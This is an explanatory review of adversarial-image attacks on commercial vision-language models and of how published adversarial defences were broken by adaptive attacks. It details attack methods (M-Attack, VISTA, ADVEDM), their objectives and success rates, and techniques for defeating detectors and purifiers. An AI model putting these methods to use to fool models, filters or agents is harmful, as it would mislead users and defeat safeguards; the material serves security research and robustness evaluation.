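Whisper, a widely used speech model that OpenAI released in 2022, still uses frequency analysis. It first converts sound into the strengths of different frequency bands and discards the phase, so different waveforms can produce the same input to its neural network. This alone does not show that Whisper would recognize a particular distorted command.

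The results on transfer are the least certain to apply to audio-language models. The review's experiments compared models that researchers had trained separately, but developers of audio-language models often start from the same pre-trained speech encoder. Attacks on retinal images transferred much better between models that shared pre-training, and the same could be true for speech.

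## Commercial vision-language models

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell access to vision-language models but keep the parameters secret. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly fooled these models with pictures they made using only open image encoders. In one test, three commercial models described a slightly altered photograph of a dog as a set of crafting tools. These pictures make the model misread what it receives, whereas a picture with text that appears after downscaling gives the model a real message to read.

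### Matching the features of another picture

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into features, a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The attacker works only on the first part. Given a source picture $x$, which people will see, and a target picture $x_t$, which the model should describe, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings their features together on a surrogate encoder $f$:

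$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. MedFocusLeak used the same approach on medical scans.

The usual explanation for why adversarial images transfer between models is that encoders trained on similar data arrange pictures similarly. Two versions of CLIP, trained separately on captioned pictures, produce different numbers for the same photograph, but both place pictures of dogs near each other and far from pictures of tools. If an altered picture of a dog moves close to the tools in one encoder, it has probably moved toward them in the other too. The language model then receives features that resemble those of tools and describes tools.

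Early attacks of this kind rarely worked on commercial models. The change to the image has to affect an unknown encoder, and the effect then has to persist through the connecting layer and the language model.

### M-Attack

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, started from the failures of earlier attacks, which had spread their noise almost evenly over the picture. When these attacks failed, the models gave vague descriptions, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 29% of cases on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and in 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. The noise had affected the models' output without giving them anything specific to describe.

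The researchers' own method, M-Attack, repeats a short cycle:

1. Cut a random crop out of the altered picture and enlarge it to full size.
2. Take the target picture, either whole or cropped in the same way.
3. Compute the features of both on several CLIP encoders and average the cosine similarities.
4. Change the pixels inside the crop slightly in the direction that raises this average, and clip any change that exceeds the budget.

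With $S$ and $T$ for the random crops and $f_1,\dots,f_m$ for the encoders, the attack approximately solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{S,T}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(S(x+\delta)\big),\,f_j\big(T(x_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Cropping makes each part of the picture resemble the target on its own, so the attack cannot rely on a pattern that works on the surrogates only when they see the whole image. The crops also overlap. If the picture and the crops are square and each crop keeps at least half of the picture's area, its sides are at least 71% as long as the picture's, so every crop contains the middle 41% of the width and height. The attack therefore refines the centre, where the main object often is, at every step.

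The encoders in the ensemble also complement each other, because those that divide the picture into small patches contribute fine detail and those that use larger patches preserve the overall shape.

Matching whole pictures without cropping gave the highest similarity between source and target on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. The attack had overfitted to the surrogates, as simple transfer attacks on classifiers do. Li and colleagues report that attacks with cropping had success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

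### Steadier gradients in the successor

The same laboratory published an improved version in February 2026, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's steps often pulled in unrelated directions. Even when two crops overlapped by 60%, their gradients were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

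The researchers attribute this partly to the fixed grid of patches that vision transformers use. Moving the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch, and attention then spreads the differences through the network. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much more consistent.

Cropping the target caused a second problem because it changes the attack's goal, whereas cropping the source changes which part of the picture the attack works on. If the target is a train in a canyon and one crop contains mostly rock, the step using that crop pushes the source towards rock.

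The new version averages the gradients of ten source crops before each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is 19% of the original variance. Adding more crops cannot bring it below 10%, because errors that the crops share do not cancel out.

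The attack also crops the target only lightly and adds a few similar pictures from a public collection, so that it aims at the general subject instead of one exact image. It uses momentum, and its surrogates are four CLIP encoders that span three patch sizes, chosen after a comparison of several combinations. Together, these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from almost zero to about 0.2.

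### Success by model

A later revision of the paper tests both versions on newer commercial models with a budget of 16/255. The attacks are targeted, so an attack succeeds if the model's description resembles the target picture.

| Target model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | Successor, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | Successor, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
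| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

*Source: Zhao and colleagues. Each pair consists of a source picture and a target picture.*

OpenAI's three models resisted best, partly because of the choice of surrogates. When the researchers added two encoders of other kinds to the four CLIP encoders, the success rate on these models rose to between 73% and 83%. With a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255, the successor attack succeeded on only 13% to 20% of pictures against the OpenAI models and 20% against Gemini, but 57% against Grok.

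Differences of a few points in these tests mean little, because the successor's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76% in one of the paper's experiments and 58% in another, apparently with the same settings and pictures.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack fooled GPT-5 on 93% to 98% of pictures, but GPT-6 Astra on only 40%. Among Anthropic's models, the measured success rate was higher on the newer one. Zhao and colleagues measured 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whereas a different team measured 9% on the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The companies do not publish their encoders, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model resists attacks because of deliberate training or because its encoder happens to differ from the surrogates.

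Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. The successor still worked on 99% of pictures at GPT-5's highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons, was fooled 98% of the time. In some cases, o3 detected something odd, inspected the area and still described the target.

### How far feature matching explains transfer

The new attack can transfer when its surrogate encoders were trained on pictures without captions. In an experiment on older models, Zhao and colleagues ran it with two DINOv2 encoders, and it succeeded on 91% of pictures on GPT-4o and 81% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would be unexpected if encoders agreed because they learned from similar captioned pictures. Similar photographs may therefore be enough to produce similar features.

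On Claude 3.7, however, the DINOv2 pair reached only 5%. Two pairs of CLIP encoders with small patches reached 6% and 16%, while a pair with larger patches reached 70%. A model that resists one set of surrogates may therefore be easy to fool with another, and for some targets an encoder's patch size can evidently matter as much as its training data.

Models agree less on which parts of a picture matter. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the fifth of a picture's patches that each model treated as most important, and measured agreement as the shared area divided by the combined area. The open vision-language model LLaVA and a large CLIP encoder scored 0.112, which is no better than chance, since picking a fifth of the patches at random for each model would give about 0.111.

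This is consistent with the feature-matching explanation, since two encoders can both group a picture with pictures of dogs while relying on different parts of it. But it suggests an attacker who follows a surrogate's attention will put much of the noise in regions the target hardly uses. The regions that CLIP links to a written description of the picture agreed better with LLaVA's, at 0.223. Covering those regions also damaged the models' captions more than covering the same number of random patches.

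The attack proposed by Zhang and colleagues therefore concentrates on the regions that match a caption. If $M_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ to the caption and $\bar M$ is the average relevance, the pixel's budget is

$$\epsilon_i=r\,\epsilon+(1-r)\,\epsilon\,\frac{M_i}{\bar M}$$

The first term spreads a share $r$ of the budget evenly, and the second divides the rest by relevance. The attack then pushes the picture's features away from those of the caption and the original picture. It also pushes the features of the patches that belong to each noun in the caption away from their original values.

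The attack is untargeted, so any sufficiently wrong description counts as a success. With several CLIP surrogates and random transformations of the picture, it succeeded on 80.0% of pictures against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against GPT-5.4. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7%, respectively.

The average budget was 8/255, but individual pixels can change by much more. For example, the attack might spread a fifth of the budget evenly over the picture and distribute the rest by relevance. If the described object fills a fifth of the picture and relevance is zero elsewhere, pixels on the object may change by nearly 34 colour steps out of 255. A comparison with an attack that allows eight steps everywhere is therefore not quite like for like.

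Another 2026 method, SGHA-Attack (for "semantic-guided hierarchical alignment" of features), succeeded on only 1% to 4% of pictures when Zhao and colleagues tested it on the six commercial models in the table above. Its developers had not released the generated images it uses as reference points, so the team used the official code's fallback, which takes the target picture itself. The test may understate what the full method can do, and the team that ran it developed a rival attack.

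### VISTA

VISTA questions a vision-language model to find out which parts of an image matter, then computes the noise on surrogate models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes two versions. One questions the target itself, while the other questions an open model, Qwen3-VL, and sends the target nothing until the image is finished.

The attack first asks the model to describe the unaltered picture. It then covers a small square with grey, in 40 different places in turn, and asks three questions each time: one for a neutral description, one about the thing the attacker wants the model to see, and one that encourages the model to see it. With the first description, this makes 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries per picture.

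Each covered region's score is a weighted average of four measurements of the model's answers. The measurement with the largest weight is how much the neutral description changed. Two others are how readily the model mentioned the target, one when asked about it and the other when encouraged to see it. The fourth is how far the neutral description moved from the source's subject towards the target's.

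The scores form a map of the picture. VISTA allows more noise where the scores are high, up to 16/255, and less elsewhere. It also gives more weight to surrogates whose attention resembles the map. It then runs a feature-matching attack on eight open encoders. VISTA uses the target's answers to choose where the noise goes, but not to compute it.

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
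|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, with queries | 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questioning Qwen3-VL | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questioning the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

*Source: Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, with 100 pairs of pictures. AttackVLM is a 2023 method, and FOA-Attack also matches the features of individual patches.*

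### What the queries add

The difference between 97% and 93% on GPT-5 is four images out of 100, and the 95% confidence intervals (91.5% to 99.0% and 86.3% to 96.6%) overlap widely. M-Attack reached 96% without querying any model. These figures are not good evidence that querying GPT-5 helped.

Querying a model to build the map did matter on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where VISTA's success rate fell from 70% to 19% without the map, about the same as FOA-Attack's. A map made with Qwen3-VL still gave 64%, so an open model could provide most of the benefit. With 61 queries to the target, VISTA reached 90%, 79% and 59% on the three models, slightly less than with 121 queries to Qwen3-VL and none to the target. Using more than 121 queries to the target added at most two percentage points.

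Another possible explanation for the result on Claude is the choice of surrogates. VISTA favours encoders with large patches, the kind that transferred best to Claude 3.7 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. However, removing VISTA's weighting of surrogates reduced success on Sonnet 4.6 only to 56%, so the weighting is unlikely to be the main reason.

The small gap applies only to the way VISTA uses queries. VISTA queries the target before making the picture and never corrects the result, whereas the hybrid attacks on image classifiers used the target's scores to improve a transferred example. A vision-language model returns text instead of scores, which gives an attack less information for improving the picture. AttackVLM used its queries to refine the picture and almost always failed, but it is an old method with a weak starting point. The table includes no attack that refines a VISTA or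 M-Attack picture with further queries.

The 121 queries cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per picture, depending on the model, which would not deter many attackers. The version that queries Qwen3-VL runs on the attacker's own hardware, so the attacker pays no fees to the target's provider, and limiting queries to the target would not affect the attack.

VISTA also lost its advantage on Claude when the perturbation limit was lowered to 8/255. At that limit, the version that queries the target succeeded on 5% of pictures, the same as FOA-Attack. It still succeeded on 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini.

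### Filtering the picture first

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied common filters to 50 of VISTA's pictures before sending them to GPT-4o and GPT-5.

| Filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 78% | 64% |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

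Compression and resizing barely affected the attack, probably because the broad shapes it changes resemble the target and survive a loss of fine detail. Blurring and added noise stopped about a third of the attacks. With 50 pictures, each rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attack against a stronger filter, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. A mild setting reduced the attack's success rate to 72% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. A stronger setting reduced it to between 6% and 8%, but at that strength the filter comes close to generating a new picture. Neither team measured how much the filters worsen descriptions of ordinary pictures, which a company would need to know before using one. The attacks were also not designed to evade the filters.

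Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 VISTA pictures by hand to the companies' ordinary websites and reported a 92% success rate. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a whole product. But the same attack averaged only 79% across the three models in the main test. The researchers do not explain how they selected the 100 pictures, and if they favoured pictures that had already worked, the 92% would mostly show that the websites' processing does not undo the attack.

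### How researchers judge success

Unlike a classifier's label, a description can be partly right. In these studies, the target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.3 counts as a success. A stricter threshold changes VISTA's results considerably.

| Minimum rating for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
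|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

*Source: Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, for the version that questions the target.*

The low threshold roughly matches what people consider a success. Three annotators, who did not know the automatic verdicts, judged 300 answers from the version that questions Qwen3-VL. Their majority agreed with the automatic verdict in 93.7% of cases. So the model usually describes something like the target, but often with few of its details.

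A second measure counts how many of a target picture's three keywords the description mentions or implies. GPT-5's descriptions under VISTA matched at least one keyword for 91% of pictures, at least two for 39% and all three for 22%. Under M-Attack, they matched at least two for 63%. The attacks score about the same on the usual measure, at 97% and 96%, but the descriptions under M-Attack covered more of the target.

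The keyword measure needs a baseline, because an unrelated description can contain a matching word by chance. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, AttackVLM almost never succeeded on GPT-6 Astra, yet 13% to 14% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords.

### Which pictures, and who would notice

The source pictures come from a collection used in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The researchers paired them with unrelated targets, such as a pizza with elephants and a butterfly with a train. Most of the main figures are based on 100 such pairs. In the larger test by Zhao and colleagues, the successor's success rate fell on all five models, by up to 15 percentage points. Successful attacks tended to have uncluttered target pictures with the main object in the centre. Attackers might therefore do better than these averages if they can choose the target picture freely,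 and worse if they need a particular cluttered scene.

The papers describe the changes as subtle or even indistinguishable. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing people 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order. At 16/255, participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognised 27% of the altered pictures. Participants therefore missed most of the altered pictures even though they were looking for them, but the changes were visible in many. Someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice less.

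### From a wrong description to harm

The prompt in the main tests was to describe the picture. Rewording it changed VISTA's success by at most three points, but every version was still a request for a description. No experiment tested the commercial models with a specific question on which a decision depended, such as whether the road ahead was clear.

A completely wrong description can be harmful when nobody compares it with the picture. For example, someone might try to make an automatic filter describe a banned image as harmless, or a blind person who relies on a spoken description could be misled. In other settings the mistake would be obvious. When Zhao and colleagues applied their attack to chest X-rays, Claude 3.7 gave descriptions that resembled the unrelated target pictures 83% of the time. A doctor would hardly mistake such a description for a radiology report.

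Software can also reject such mistakes. *ADVEDM* (2025) examines agents in which a vision-language model controls a car or a robot arm. The model compares the image with its task, reasons step by step and produces a plan, which other software converts into control commands. If an attack replaces the whole scene, the image no longer fits the task. For example, if a robot arm has to pick up a cup but the model detects a train, the system will probably report an error instead of making a dangerous movement.

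The attack in *ADVEDM* therefore tries to change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. If $D_i$ is the part of the agent's decision that concerns object $i$, and $D'_i$ is the same part after the attack, the goal for a chosen object $t$ is

$$\min\ \mathrm{sim}(D'_t,D_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{sim}(D'_i,D_i)>\kappa\ \text{ for every other object } i$$

where $\kappa$ sets how similar the other parts must remain. To remove an object, the attack finds the patches whose features best match the object's name and changes them to resemble blank patches. To add one, it gives a patch of background the features of a picture of that object. In both cases, it keeps the features of the remaining patches, and the attention they receive, close to the original.

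Across five open models, removing an object worked 76.8% of the time and preserved 66.7% of the other content. Adding one worked 70.2% of the time and preserved 71.6%. Attacks that disturbed the whole picture worked 74% to 85% of the time but preserved only 11% to 19%. They would look at least as dangerous by success rate alone, but they would more often leave the agent without a usable plan. In the driving and robot-arm tasks, the more precise attack succeeded over 70% and 64% of the time, respectively.

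These figures assume the attacker has the same image encoder as the agent. *ADVEDM* considers this realistic because developers of such agents often use a public encoder unchanged and train only the language model on their own data. The makers of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude do not publish their encoders, so an attacker would have to transfer a precise change to an unknown one. M-Attack and VISTA do transfer, but they replace the subject of the whole picture. A 97% success rate at that task does not show how often an attacker could make a robot running on GPT-5 overlook one object and carry on with its work.

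## Published defences re-tested by attackers who know them

Most defences against adversarial examples do well in the paper that introduces them and worse once someone designs an attack against them. Between 2018 and 2022, three teams re-tested 31 published defences, usually giving the attacker full knowledge of how each one worked. Twenty-nine held up less well than their developers had reported, and the other two involved training the network on adversarial examples.

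### Why the attacker should know the design

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a security mechanism should work even if the attacker knows its design. A defender may still keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, but it must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to the model's scores fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones.

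An adaptive attack follows from this principle. Someone designs it after the defence is complete, using everything there is to know about the defence. Developers have often tested against existing attacks with default settings instead, which Carlini and colleagues consider of very limited use. The definition of robust accuracy explains why. It is the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label:

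$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts as wrong if even one allowed change $\delta$ causes an error. Nobody can try every change, because a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and moving each by up to eight steps in either direction gives about $10^{3780}$ versions. An attack tries a tiny fraction of them, so the measured accuracy is at least $R$ and may be far above it. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial input within the budget, or the search may have missed one.

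### How a defence can obstruct the search

An attacker with full access to a model normally follows the gradient of the loss to find adversarial inputs. Some defences make that gradient useless without removing those inputs, an effect called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and a way for an attacker to overcome each.

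A gradient is "shattered" if some step in the defence has no useful slope. Rounding every colour to one of 16 levels is an example. Almost any tiny change to the image leaves the rounded version the same, so the computed gradient is zero. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth function when computing the gradient backwards. If the step is a preprocessor $g$ that returns nearly the same image it received, the simplest replacement is to pretend that it does nothing:

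$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker passes the image through the preprocessor, finds the direction that raises the loss at the preprocessed image, and moves the original image in that direction. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes works far worse, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

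Some defences randomly alter the input or the network on each run, which makes the gradient random, so a gradient computed on one run may be useless on the next. Attackers can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging that helps printed attacks keep working when the viewpoint changes. Here they average the gradient over random draws of the defence instead of simulated views.

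Gradients vanish or explode when a defence processes the image many times in a row, because the gradient through the whole chain is a product of many factors. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged. If $g$ is the defence's processing, the attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ satisfies $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then adjusts $z$. This requires the gradient of $h$ but not that of $g$.

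Developers can often spot these problems in their own results. An attack that uses the model's parameters should do at least as well as one that does not, and many small steps should beat a single large one. Allowing larger changes to the image should help, and with no limit every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. If any of these expectations fails, the attack's search for adversarial examples is probably at fault.

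### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The method replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros showing how many thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 turns the next zero into a one. Many researchers thought adversarial examples arose because networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, and the encoding was meant to prevent this.

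The developers knew that ordinary gradient attacks do not work on such codes, so they designed one that did. The encoded network kept 50% accuracy against this attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to about 8/255. When they also trained the network on examples from the attack, it kept 80%.

Their paper had already reported that adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred to this one reduced its accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knew nothing about the encoding was doing better than the developers' own attack with full access.

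Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward direction and used BPDA in the backward direction. For the threshold $k/l$, where $l$ is the number of levels, they replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with the ramp

$$\hat\tau_k(x)=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

The ramp slopes wherever the colour value is above the threshold, so the attacker learns which way to push a pixel even while the pixel's code stays the same. After enough pushes in one direction, its value crosses a threshold and the code changes.

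| Network | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the changed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

*Source: Athalye and colleagues.*

Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. The network with the encoding had been trained on examples from a weak attack, which gave it little protection against stronger attacks.

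### The nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers, including the one on thermometer encoding, that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the attack limits set in the original papers.

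| Defence | Obstruction | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

*Source: Athalye and colleagues. The datasets and budgets differ between rows.*

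The developers of random resizing had called an attack on many random patterns at once "computationally impossible". Their defence can produce 12,528 combinations of size and position, but expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a small sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

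An attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 45% of the time. The defence replaces each image of a handwritten digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. Some of the images the network can produce are themselves adversarial, so a perfect version of the defence would have let them through. The real version finds the nearest image imprecisely, which accidentally disrupted many of these adversarial images.

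### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Almost no developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences from three major conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. They contacted all the developers beforehand, and every team agreed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

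A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Most of the work went into finding which part of the defence mattered and choosing a loss that was highest when the attack succeeded.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately obstructs gradients. It sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between small plateaus and its slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Their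 attack takes two million gradient computations per image, which is feasible for an attacker with enough time.

Another of the thirteen tries to detect attacks by adding random noise $\eta$ to the input. If $z_i$ is the score for label $i$ and $y$ is the label the model chose, the detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]$$

and rejects the input if this is too large for any other label. The first part is large when noise often changes the model's answer. The second is large when the model is unusually confident. Attacks that maximise the loss produce overconfident answers, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change stop right beside the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. Both kinds are therefore easy to detect, and the developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

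Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. A similar method hid altered medical images from detectors. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some clean images. The detector's developers had also tried averaging over noise, but with a loss that still rewarded overconfidence.

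Complexity can also hide simple faults. One defence combined three networks, four scores and random sampling, and it mislabelled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly and expect an error within about 20 tries.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real published ones, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the published ones. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

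The same problem has appeared in other fields. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports bypassing twelve defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them, though most had originally reported rates near zero. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the problem in research on model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. Developers of defences that change the gradients were still testing them with fixed attacks, and simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

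### Defences that adjust at test time

A static defence does the same computation for every input. Some newer defences instead run an optimisation on each input before answering, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They also measured how well each underlying network did without the defence, and how much longer each answer took with it.

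| What the defence does for each input | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Network alone | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise the network's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the image look clean to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
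| Restores structure shared by transformed copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Cleans the image in a single step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Corrects the network's internal features | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Makes two altered copies get the same answer | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

*Source: Croce and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The defence that corrects internal features had a budget of 2/255, and its reported figure is the researchers' own reproduction of a published 50%.*

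Four of the nine defences lost more than half their apparent robustness. The five in the upper rows started from a network that was already robust, and none made it more robust. The generative model did protect a network that had no protection, but much less than adversarial training does, and adversarial training adds no time per answer.

Some of the inflated figures came from how the testing software handles failed attacks. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. Several teams ran it on the underlying network and then tested the defended network on the resulting images. Since the underlying network was already robust, most of these images were unaltered, and the defended network classified them well. The differential-equation defence scored 60.9% accuracy this way. Its accuracy was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues tested it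 on altered versions of every image, including those that had failed to fool the underlying network.

### Purification with diffusion models

Many recent purifiers use diffusion models. The best known is DiffPure, the filter that weakened transferred attacks on commercial vision-language models. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

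These defences are hard to test because they are random and slow and take many steps. The simplest version of BPDA, which computes gradients as if the defence did nothing, helps little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression because they return nearly the same image they received. A diffusion model redraws even a clean image, so the approximation gives the wrong gradient.

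An attacker with enough computing power can calculate the true gradient instead. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested this on 64 images that a system with a diffusion purifier had classified correctly. After 100 attack steps, the system still classified nine of them correctly (14.1%), though with so few images the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. The purifier's random redrawing also causes some errors by itself, so the attack may not have caused every failure. The experiment occupied two high-end graphics processors for two days, and an earlier attempt with an approximate gradient had used about 2,000 hours of processor time. A high reported accuracy could easily reflect how much computation a thorough test requires. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

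### Adversarial training

The two defences that survived in 2018 both used adversarial training. In the standard version, developers replace ordinary training with

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each batch of images, an attack searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and the network then learns to label the altered images correctly. An attack of seven steps makes training about eight times as expensive, since each step needs a gradient and the parameter update needs one more.

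Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the original version on CIFAR-10. A late-2020 edition of *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which describes a public leaderboard, gives 44.04% for the same method under AutoAttack. This three-point drop is small compared with the other defences' losses.

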